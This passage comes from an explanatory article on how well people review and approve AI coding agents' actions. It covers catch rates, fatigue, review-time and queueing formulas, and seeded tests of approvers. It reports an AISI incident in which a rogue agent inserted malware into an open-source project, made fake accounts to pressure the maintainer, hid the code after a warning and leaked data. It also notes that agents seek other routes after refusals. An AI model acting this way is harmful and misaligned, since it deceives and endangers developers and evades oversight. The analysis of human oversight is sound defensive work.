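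People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so 5% may be the more realistic figure for someone who has been working for hours.

### Why did so many testers approve it?

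Time pressure may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the experiment, because nobody varied how long the testers had and Anthropic published no decision times. Those times would help explain the approvals. A tester who approved within a second probably hadn't read the command, while one who took 20 seconds may have read it and misunderstood it, or understood it and decided that it didn't matter.

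Anthropic's testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and a command that wipes a folder in a throwaway environment destroys nothing that anybody needs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study in which people checked an agent's code, one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes. On the other hand, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the command was more obviously dangerous than many that do damage in practice. The catch rate on people's own machines could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. With so many testers, chance would probably shift the figure by no more than about two percentage points, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the study's design.

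Anthropic also published no false alarm rate from the experiment for either reviewer. This is a serious omission, because a reviewer that blocked 89% of all commands at random would match the automated reviewer's catch rate. For people, a rough substitute is the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in ordinary use, about 3%, although these users are a different group from the testers. Early in a session, testers refused the dangerous command 17% of the time, which suggests that they could tell it from routine ones to some extent. After 50 prompts they refused it 5% of the time, hardly more than the ordinary rate, which suggests that many were by then approving almost regardless of what the prompt contained.

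The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, which researchers have also found with repeated browser warnings. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with, because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Long sessions may also have involved harder tasks. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. Even random timing would not make the groups fully comparable, because a tester who finished after 30 prompts could not have seen the dangerous one after 50.

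People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people who didn't work in software approved or refused each of 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and wrongly refused about 6% of the actions the task required. They took about eight seconds per action on average.

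Much of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6% probably comes from how often bad requests appeared and how easy they were to recognize. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and participants had judged examples of similar actions beforehand. Even so, 88% of Yan's participants let the agent phone the airport, which the user hadn't requested, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. They may have judged actions more by how much they would mind them than by whether the user had authorized them.

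Another 44 people in Yan's experiment saw only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved the other eight actions. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who saw all 18 prompts. Seeing fewer prompts evidently didn't make people more careful here, although 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used the experiment to justify a product change and chose which results to publish. On his blog the next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that people tire of constant confirmations and that auto mode is a better solution. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hidden instructions. Given how users describe their own habits, it is plausible that people miss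 most dangerous commands during long sessions, but it is much less certain whether they catch closer to 10% or 30% of them on real projects.

### How people treat prompts in their own work

Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% when Anthropic reported the figure in March 2026, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% in a few months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands. Auto mode also became available in March, and people who switched to it no longer count toward the figure in the same way.

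Users reject 39% of plans, which outline what the agent intends to do, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. This suggests that people push back when they are given something readable and asked to decide only occasionally. It doesn't prove that they neglect permission prompts, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but would rarely refuse a harmless command for that reason.

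The 97% approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode without permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. If such rules mostly cover routine commands, the commands that still need approval should be riskier than average, which would make a 97% approval rate more worrying.

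Developers seem to check an agent's code more carefully than its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code won't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the code.

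In that survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. The survey data can't show why. One possible reason is that people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). Most (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers had been this careful, far more than 14% of them would probably have stopped a clearly dangerous command. The two groups worked under different conditions, but people may also overestimate how careful they are.

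Agents often look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, so an approver who catches one bad command may need to recognize the next version of it too. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals.

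### Does manual approval let more harm through?

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model scored each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

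These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flag. The table uses invented numbers in which manual approval and auto mode lead to the same amount of harm.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
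| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example, manual approval looks more than twice as dangerous only because the safety systems flag fewer of its harmless sessions. Anthropic's account doesn't include the numbers needed to rule out this explanation.

Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and anyone who follows this advice will use manual approval where serious damage is most likely. The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% could therefore reflect differences in the work as well as the quality of review. Manual approval failed to stop some seriously harmful actions, but we can't conclude that auto mode would have stopped them.

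Public reports of accidents give a better idea of how user review fails. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, mostly from GitHub, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers concluded that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those reports, the user had let actions run without approving them individually, and in 31 the prompt didn't provide enough information for an informed decision, so six reports must have involved both problems.

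In about three quarters of the reports where user review played a part, the user had given up approving each action. Better prompts or more time to decide wouldn't have helped these users unless they had persuaded them to keep the prompts on. Restrictive safeguards can lead users to turn them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

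These reports can't show how often people catch harmful commands, because users rarely post about the ones they refuse. The reports also leave out some failures, because people can't report harm they never notice. In the reports that made clear whether users had noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed it only later and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases where users remained unaware, and these typically involved an agent quietly leaking passwords or keys.

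### Looking without finding the problem

Approvers can also look at a request and still miss the danger. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this with finished code, first by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when they were short of time. One said they became "more mindless" when rushing because the work just had to get done, and another said that when really busy they might not even realize they were checking less. We can't measure how much time pressure reduced checking from memories of everyday work, but these accounts suggest that some people don't notice the change as it happens.

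The researchers then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed automatic checks, which made the problem obvious. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, and they could read the code, change it and run their own tests.

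People fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what the task required, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code left refunds out of a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people ran a test that revealed the defect but didn't recognize it.

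Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Checking for longer may have helped, but the longer time also includes time spent repairing the code. Participants weren't assigned different amounts of time, so we can't infer from this difference what a deadline would do. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

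Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the code. In 34 of the 43 such cases with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is another reason to doubt developers who say they read requests carefully, because they may believe they do without knowing what they overlook.

An obvious failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result should be tested with more. If the pattern holds, an approver who has just stopped a dangerous command may relax again after a few harmless ones.

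Participants in this experiment could investigate much more easily than someone looking at a permission prompt. They also had more reason to be suspicious, since four of the six tasks contained a defect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an agent that proposes `make clean && make`, a standard way to delete old build files and recompile a program. As with `cargo build`, the effect depends on the project's files, which the command doesn't show.

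### A harmful change that people stopped

People sometimes stop a harmful action even when an agent pressures them to approve it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of several AI models. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that someone in charge of the project must accept. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

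*Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (SC Media, 2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, says that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent then altered the code to hide this, argued with Demir and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It had also created a second account, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair".

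Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

The maintainer was in a better position than most people who approve an agent's commands. The change was unrequested and came from a stranger, and none of the maintainer's own work stopped while it waited. Anyone could read the code, comment on it or test it. A Claude Code user usually has to decide alone about a step in work they want finished. The case supports giving approvers time, a second opinion and a safe place to test a proposal, but we can't tell from one success how often such reviews work. AISI described the margin in several of the cases it found as narrow because the outcome depended on human vigilance.

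The institute had no step of its own for approving the agent's actions. The unauthorized behavior began on July 25, and staff discovered it on July 28, after security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network.

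## How much time does a proper review need?

Demir could spend as long as necessary testing the suspicious code. Most people who approve agents' actions can't, so it helps to know the minimum time a careful decision takes. A reviewer needs at least enough time to read the text, plus time to work out what the action would do.

### A lower limit from reading speed

Adults silently read English nonfiction at 238 words a minute on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of how judges review search warrants. Published speeds for code review are much lower. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for engineers checking their own programs, though the engineers still found only somewhat more than half the defects. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, advises reviewers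 to stay below 500 lines an hour.

The table applies these speeds to three requests. It assumes eight words per line of code, 15 seconds to work out the command's effect, and 30 seconds to check the message's recipient and facts.

| Request | Reading at 238 words a minute | Reading and checking |
|---|---|---|
| The one-line `sed` command from Codex | 1 second | about 15 seconds |
| A 200-word message | 50 seconds | about 80 seconds |
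| A 300-line code change | 10 minutes | 36 to 90 minutes |

When a short command such as `python3 setup.py` runs a script, reviewing the script adds to these times. At the published speeds, a 60-line script takes between 7 and 18 minutes to review.

Some approvers can safely go faster than the table suggests. For example, someone who has already read fifty messages based on the same template only needs to read what has changed. Skimming at 650 words a minute would cut the reading time for the message to 18 seconds, but it makes people likely to miss small details such as a wrong recipient or an extra zero.

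Meeting the lower limit doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Even the slower, better-informed group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved about a third of the forbidden actions.

### How long judges take over search warrants

Reviewing a search warrant is much like approving an AI agent's action. A police officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and waits while a judge decides whether the facts justify a search. Utah's electronic system records when the judge opens the affidavit and when they decide. De Figueiredo and colleagues used these records to study 33,465 reviews between March 2017 and January 2020.

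Judges took a median of 3 minutes and 3 seconds to review an electronic warrant application. The median was 2:50 for approvals and 6:54 for denials, and a tenth of approvals took 57 seconds or less. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. Electronic warrants don't fully explain the speed, because the median was 2:12 in 84 warrant proceedings observed for a 1985 study.

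The median affidavit had 979 words, which takes about four minutes to read at average speed. But roughly half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other material that a judge might reasonably skip. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read. A judge could read the facts of a typical affidavit within the typical review time and have just under a minute left to think about them and issue the warrant.

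De Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). They take this as a sign that judges often don't read the whole document. But a few extreme values can hide a relationship, and the data include approvals that took more than a day, perhaps because a judge left the document open. The medians suggest that judges do spend longer on longer affidavits. The table covers approved warrants that each involved a single type of crime, leaving out drug crimes because there were only 31.

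| Type of crime | Median words | Median time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

The last column divides one median by the other, so it only roughly indicates speed. Most of the pattern comes from motor vehicle cases, which are short and quick. Still, 335 to 411 words a minute is fast but possible for a trained reader.

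The fastest approvals are harder to defend. The researchers separately examined 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits for these warrants were about as long as the rest, with a median of 1,008 words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime search in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification, so reading it all would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant that, as written, let police seize a rose gold iPhone without saying whose it was. That mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who read the warrant properly would have noticed it.

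These times can show that a judge didn't read everything, but not how many approvals were wrong. Police have good reason to submit applications that meet the standard, so most may deserve approval. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approvals and found several with weak grounds, but they didn't calculate an error rate. They also acknowledge that they don't know how long a review should take. The longer times for denials may reflect closer examination of doubtful applications, but they also include the time judges spend giving the required reason for refusing.

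Utah's courts dispute the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the Utah Judiciary says that it pointed out inaccuracies almost a year before publication and that, in its own data, reviews average about 12 minutes per warrant. The alleged inaccuracies could matter, but the 12-minute average doesn't contradict a three-minute median, because a few very long reviews can greatly raise an average while hardly affecting the median. In earlier Utah data reported by The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), the average was about eight minutes, although judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in less than three. A company that publishes only the average time its approvers take could likewise hide many hasty decisions.

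### Insurance claims denied in about a second

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna appear to have spent far less time per decision than Utah's judges. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx, flagged claims where the patient's diagnosis was not on a list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. The doctors were refusing payments rather than allowing actions, but like people who approve an AI agent's actions, they were signing off on decisions that a machine had proposed.

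At average reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A doctor can't examine a patient's records in that time, and former employees said that the doctors never saw the records. Most of the warrant times leave some doubt about whether the judge read the important parts, but at an average of 1.2 seconds, the doctors almost certainly didn't.

Even so, the speed doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because a good list could produce correct denials without a doctor's help. Plaintiffs suing Cigna claimed that about 80% of appeals against its denials succeeded, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). But people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so the appeal results are weak evidence about the other 95%.

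Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said it had created the system to speed up payments for routine screenings. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

The courts haven't settled what the doctors did. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats the 1.2-second figure as an untested allegation. The judge found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again. According to Courthouse News, he let at least some plaintiffs continue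 to argue that Cigna had broken its duty to have a medical director assess whether care was necessary.

### How a queue uses up the time

Even when a minute per request would be enough, an approver may not have a minute. Someone who takes one minute per review can handle at most 60 requests an hour, and only without a break. Requests also arrive unevenly, so a queue forms well before the approver reaches that limit. The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). The average delay between a request and its decision is then

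`average delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)`

where capacity and arrivals are both numbers per hour. With 48 requests an hour, the delay is 1/12 of an hour, or 5 minutes. With 57, it is 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. An increase of less than a fifth in the number of requests makes the delay four times as long. If every review took exactly one minute, the delays would be shorter, at 3 and 10.5 minutes, but they would still rise steeply as the approver neared capacity.

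Four agents that each send 30 requests an hour produce 120 an hour, twice the 60 this approver can handle. If the agents keep sending requests while they wait for answers, the backlog grows by 60 an hour, and at the end of an eight-hour day the approver has eight hours of work left. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow beyond four requests, but each agent gets only 15 decisions an hour, so it does at most half of the work it could have done.

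A second approver working at the same speed would raise capacity to exactly 120 requests an hour. That isn't enough when requests arrive at random, because approvers can't make up the time they lose when they have nothing to review. A single approver could keep the average delay to 5 minutes by handling 132 requests an hour, but would then have only 27 seconds for each, about half the time it takes to read a 200-word message.

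### How long a review is worth paying for

Since longer reviews have diminishing returns, a simple formula can find the point at which another second stops being worth its cost. Suppose that the catch rate after t seconds of review is

`catch rate = C × (1 − exp(−t/τ))`

Here C is the highest catch rate the approver could reach with unlimited time, and τ (tau) measures how slowly they approach it. After τ seconds, the approver has reached 63% of C. Let p be the prevalence of harmful proposals, L the average loss when a harmful action goes ahead, and w the cost of each second of review. The expected net gain from reviewing one request is then

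`gain = p × L × C × (1 − exp(−t/τ)) − w × t`

One more second of review prevents an expected loss of `(pLC/τ) × exp(−t/τ)`. This amount shrinks as the review goes on, and the approver should stop when it falls to w. Solving for t gives the best review time:

`t* = τ × ln(pLC / (wτ))`

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful, a harmful action costs $10,000, C is 0.9, τ is 20 seconds and each second of review costs $0.03. Then pLC is $9 and wτ is $0.60, so t* is 20 × ln(15), or about 54 seconds. A review of this length costs about $1.62, catches 84% of harmful proposals and prevents an expected loss of $8.40.

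If a harmful action costs only $500, no amount of review is worth its cost. The first second of review would prevent an expected loss of 2.25 cents but cost 3 cents, and every later second would prevent less. With these inputs, review is worthwhile only when the loss exceeds about $667.

These inputs and the shape of the curve are all assumptions. The experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Anthropic, and Yan didn't vary how long people had, so they can't be used to estimate C or τ. The table shows how the answer changes when only one input changes.

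| Change | Best review time |
|---|---|
| None | 54 seconds |
| A harmful action costs $1,000 | 8 seconds |
| A harmful action costs $100,000 | 100 seconds |
| Each second of review costs $0.06 | 40 seconds |
| The request is harder to check (τ = 60 seconds) | 97 seconds |
| The request is very hard to check (τ = 300 seconds) | no review pays |

Making the loss ten times as large adds only 46 seconds to the review, because the approver has already caught most of what they can catch. Making harmful proposals ten times as common has the same effect, since the review time depends on p and L only through their product.

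The last two rows are less intuitive. A request that is harder to check deserves a longer review, but only until checking takes more time than it is worth. The action may still be unsafe beyond that point, but an approver working from this prompt is a poor way to check it. A clearer preview, which lowers τ, might make a review worthwhile again. Whether such a request should go to a person at all is a separate question.

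The curve overstates how much approvers learn in the first few seconds. It assumes they learn fastest at the start, but somebody facing a 200-word message may learn little until they have read it. Suppose reading takes the first 50 seconds and the curve begins only then. With a possible loss of $10,000, the best review lasts 104 seconds, costs $3.12 and still prevents $8.40. With a possible loss of $1,000, the best review that continues after the reading costs $1.74 and prevents only $0.30. For long requests, the practical choice may therefore be to read everything or nothing.

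The formula also leaves out needless refusals, which longer reviews might reduce. Two of its inputs are easy to underestimate:

- L is an average, so it has to include rare disasters. If 99 in 100 harmful actions cost nothing and the last costs $1 million, L is $10,000. It should also include losses to people outside the company, which a company might be tempted to ignore.
- A w of $0.03 a second comes to $108 an hour, which may cover the approver's time but not the idle agents or the other requests waiting in the queue.

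### What fatigue does to the calculation

The formula treats all requests alike, whether they come first or last in a session. But approvers may get worse as a session goes on, as Anthropic's testers seemed to. Turan models this decline in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). In the model, a reviewer's reliability depends on how many requests they have already handled:

`reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − capacity))`

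Reliability here is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. By the 50th review, they stop half of the dangerous actions, and from the 65th onward they stop a fifth.

Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 actions of the kind coding agents take. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score, and the reviewer saw only actions that scored at or above a cutoff. Dangerous actions went ahead without review when the cutoff was high, but when it was low, the reviewer tired and began to miss dangerous ones. The table compares the best cutoff with sending every action to the reviewer.

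| Reviewer's capacity | Share reviewed at the best cutoff | Dangerous actions let through at the best cutoff | Dangerous actions let through when everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer stopped more dangerous actions overall by seeing fewer requests. This follows from the assumed decline, as Turan says, so it isn't evidence that real people behave this way. Turan didn't measure fatigue in anyone but proposes a human study to do so. Real approvers also make mistakes when fresh and may recover after a break, which the formula doesn't allow for. The best shares of 64% and 72% aren't a reliable guide for choosing settings, because two thirds of the test actions were risky enough to need approval or blocking, presumably a far larger share than in ordinary use.

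Turan measured how far judgments of risk can differ, using language models in place of people. Three models, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labeled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic model labeled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45. If people disagree as much, two managers at the same company could put very different values of p into the formula for review time.

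Fatigue could shorten or lengthen the best review time. If it lowers the highest catch rate an approver can reach, C, from 0.9 to 0.3, the best time drops from 54 seconds to 32, because the approver gets less out of each second. But if a tired approver can still reach the same catch rate and only takes twice as long, τ rises to 40 seconds and the best time to 81. Handing the queue to someone else would be better in the first case, while slowing down would help in the second. Turan's formula can't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't include the length of a review.

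### Working out a time for a particular gate

The time a proper review needs depends on the action, the approver's skill, the possible loss and how often the agent proposes something harmful. Fifteen seconds may be plenty for the `sed` command, while a 300-line code change can need more than an hour. A company can still estimate a sensible time for its own approval gate.

The company would first need a curve showing how the catch rate changes with review time for each common type of request. It could randomly give approvers different amounts of time, such as 10, 30, 60 or 120 seconds, and add seeded tests to the queue. About 100 tests at each length would estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. The company should also record needless refusals, and spread the tests over the whole session to see how quickly its approvers tire.

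Prevalence is harder to measure because harmful proposals are rare. The company could have experts check a random sample of past requests with no time limit. If they examined 3,000 requests and found nothing harmful, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, but they wouldn't know how far below. The company would have to estimate the possible loss from incident records and estimates of what a disaster would cost, and the cost of a second of review time from wages and the value of the agents' lost time.

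The company then has to match the review time to the number of requests. If the best review takes 54 seconds, one approver can handle at most 66 requests an hour. A company whose agents send 120 requests an hour needs at least two approvers, or agents that ask less often.

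## How can a real review be told from a rubber stamp?

A company that allows its approvers 54 seconds per request still has to find out how they use that time. An approval log mostly records what they clicked and when. The signs that careless approvals leave in the log can also come from careful ones.

### Approval rates and decision times

The approval rate is weak evidence of whether a review is real when nearly all requests are harmless. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has a 61% chance of approving all of the first 100. The chance of approving 1,000 in a row is below 1%, so a run that long would suggest that the reviewer had missed something or that harmful requests were rarer than the company believed.

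Changes in the rate are more useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift as people tire. If the same mix of requests arrives all day and an approver rejects 4% in the morning but only 1% in the late afternoon, fatigue is a more likely explanation than better proposals.

A decision time below the minimum reading time is strong evidence that the approver didn't read the request after it appeared, though they may have read it earlier while watching the agent work. A long decision time is only weak evidence of a real review, since the approver may have been doing something else. It helps to compare one person's times across requests of different lengths. An approver who takes four seconds over both a one-line command and a 200-word message may have read the command but did not read the message.

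### Why a fast answer can be a careful one

An approver's fastest decisions are not necessarily their most careless, because response times can have more than one explanation. In research on moral dilemmas, a person may be slow to give a greater-good answer because they had to reason past an initial "no", or just because they rarely give that answer.

In *Meta-analysis of response-time tests*, Baron and Gürçay used 24 data sets to separate these explanations. From each person's general tendency to favor the greater good and each dilemma's tendency to produce the opposite answer, they estimated how likely each answer was. The two answers took equally long when they were equally likely, and as one became more likely, it became faster relative to the other.

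At most approval gates, approval is much more likely than refusal, so we should expect even careful people to approve faster than they refuse. For the same reason, the Utah judges' faster approvals don't show that they read those applications less carefully.

People also differ in how quickly they make decisions in general. Baron and Gürçay found that those who gave more greater-good answers were slower with both kinds of answer, which suggests that they were more cautious overall. Skill also affects speed. In the drift-diffusion example, an expert (v = 3) with wide thresholds and a neutral start takes 0.33 time units on average and approves 0.2% of harmful actions. An ordinary approver (v = 1) who narrows the thresholds to 0.61 approves 23% of harmful actions but takes the same average time, so a log of average times would not distinguish the two.

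### Opened details, edits and second opinions

Some gates record whether the approver opened the file or script behind a request. This matters for a command like `python3 setup.py`, because the prompt doesn't show what the script does. An approver who never opened the script can't have checked it, unless they already knew what was in it. The `sed` command from Codex appears in full on the screen, so there is nothing to open. Opening a file also takes only one click, so a record of it doesn't show that the approver read the file.

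Edits and refusals seem to be better evidence, because they require the approver to disagree with the agent, but they don't capture problems that people notice and leave alone. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell them apart. Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, a gap so small that the revisions alone would suggest they had noticed almost nothing.

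An approver could also notice something odd and approve the request anyway because refusing is a nuisance. They examined the request, so this isn't rubber-stamping as defined here, but the harmful action still goes ahead.

A company can also have a second person judge the same requests. Their overall agreement is a poor measure, because two people who each approve 99% of requests at random will agree 98% of the time. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the automated reviewer gave the same answer to only 23% of the dangerous commands. If each of those commands had come with 99 routine ones that both approved, their overall agreement would have been over 99%.

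The comparison should therefore focus on requests that at least one reviewer refused. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer. The second reviewer also should not benefit from approval, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends for oversight in general. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, even a perfect second reviewer would need to check about 4,000 requests to find 20 harmful ones. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the company supplies the harmful-looking requests itself.

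### How to run a seeded test

1. Choose the kinds of harm that the gate is supposed to stop, and write several proposals of each kind. The approver must be able to work out the right answer from the prompt and the user's instructions.
2. Write a harmless control to go with each one. If the test proposal deletes a folder the user needs, the control could delete a temporary folder that the agent created.
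3. Insert both at random points in the queue, in the same format as real requests.
4. Disconnect the approve button from the action, so that the harness discards the test proposal whatever the approver answers. The agent shouldn't see the answer either, because a refusal might send it looking for another route.
5. Record the answer, the decision time and, for refusals, the reason.
6. Tell the approver at once that it was a test, so that nobody spends an hour investigating an attack that never happened.

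The fourth step needs care in real work. Anthropic kept its test harmless by changing only the text on the screen. If a company changed the text this way and let the real command run after an approval, the approver would have authorized something they had never seen. After the approver responds to the altered text, the harness should show the real request and ask for a separate decision.

The first step is harder than it sounds. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from an online game played 40,000 times, and its author agrees that several of the prompts were ambiguous. One concerned access to `.zshrc`, a shell settings file. Access to this file exposes passwords only if the user keeps them there, and the player couldn't know whether the user did. A wrong answer to such a prompt reflects missing context more than inattention.

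The harmless controls are necessary because an approver could catch every test by refusing everything unusual. Without controls, that person would look perfect.

### How many tests are enough?

If an approver's true catch rate is p, the chance of missing all 20 tests is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so we can be 95% confident that an approver who misses all 20 has a catch rate below about 14%. By the same reasoning, an approver who catches all 20 has a catch rate above about 86%.

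Twenty tests can distinguish an approver who catches almost nothing from one who catches almost everything, but they are much less informative about approvers in between. Someone who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. Showing that an approver catches more than 95% would take 59 tests without a miss, and showing more than 99% would take 299.

A company can get a more precise figure by pooling a whole team's tests, but the pooled figure won't show who missed what kind of request or why. These calculations also assume that the tests are independent and equally difficult. Twenty versions of the same deletion command would mostly measure whether the approver recognizes that command.

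### Separating ability from inclination

An approver might miss tests because they can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or because they need very strong signs of danger before refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two causes.

Imagine that every request gives the approver some impression of danger. Harmful requests give a stronger impression on average, but some look routine, and some harmless requests look alarming. The approver refuses whatever seems more dangerous than a certain level. The theory describes this with two numbers:

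- Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. At zero, the approver can't tell them apart.
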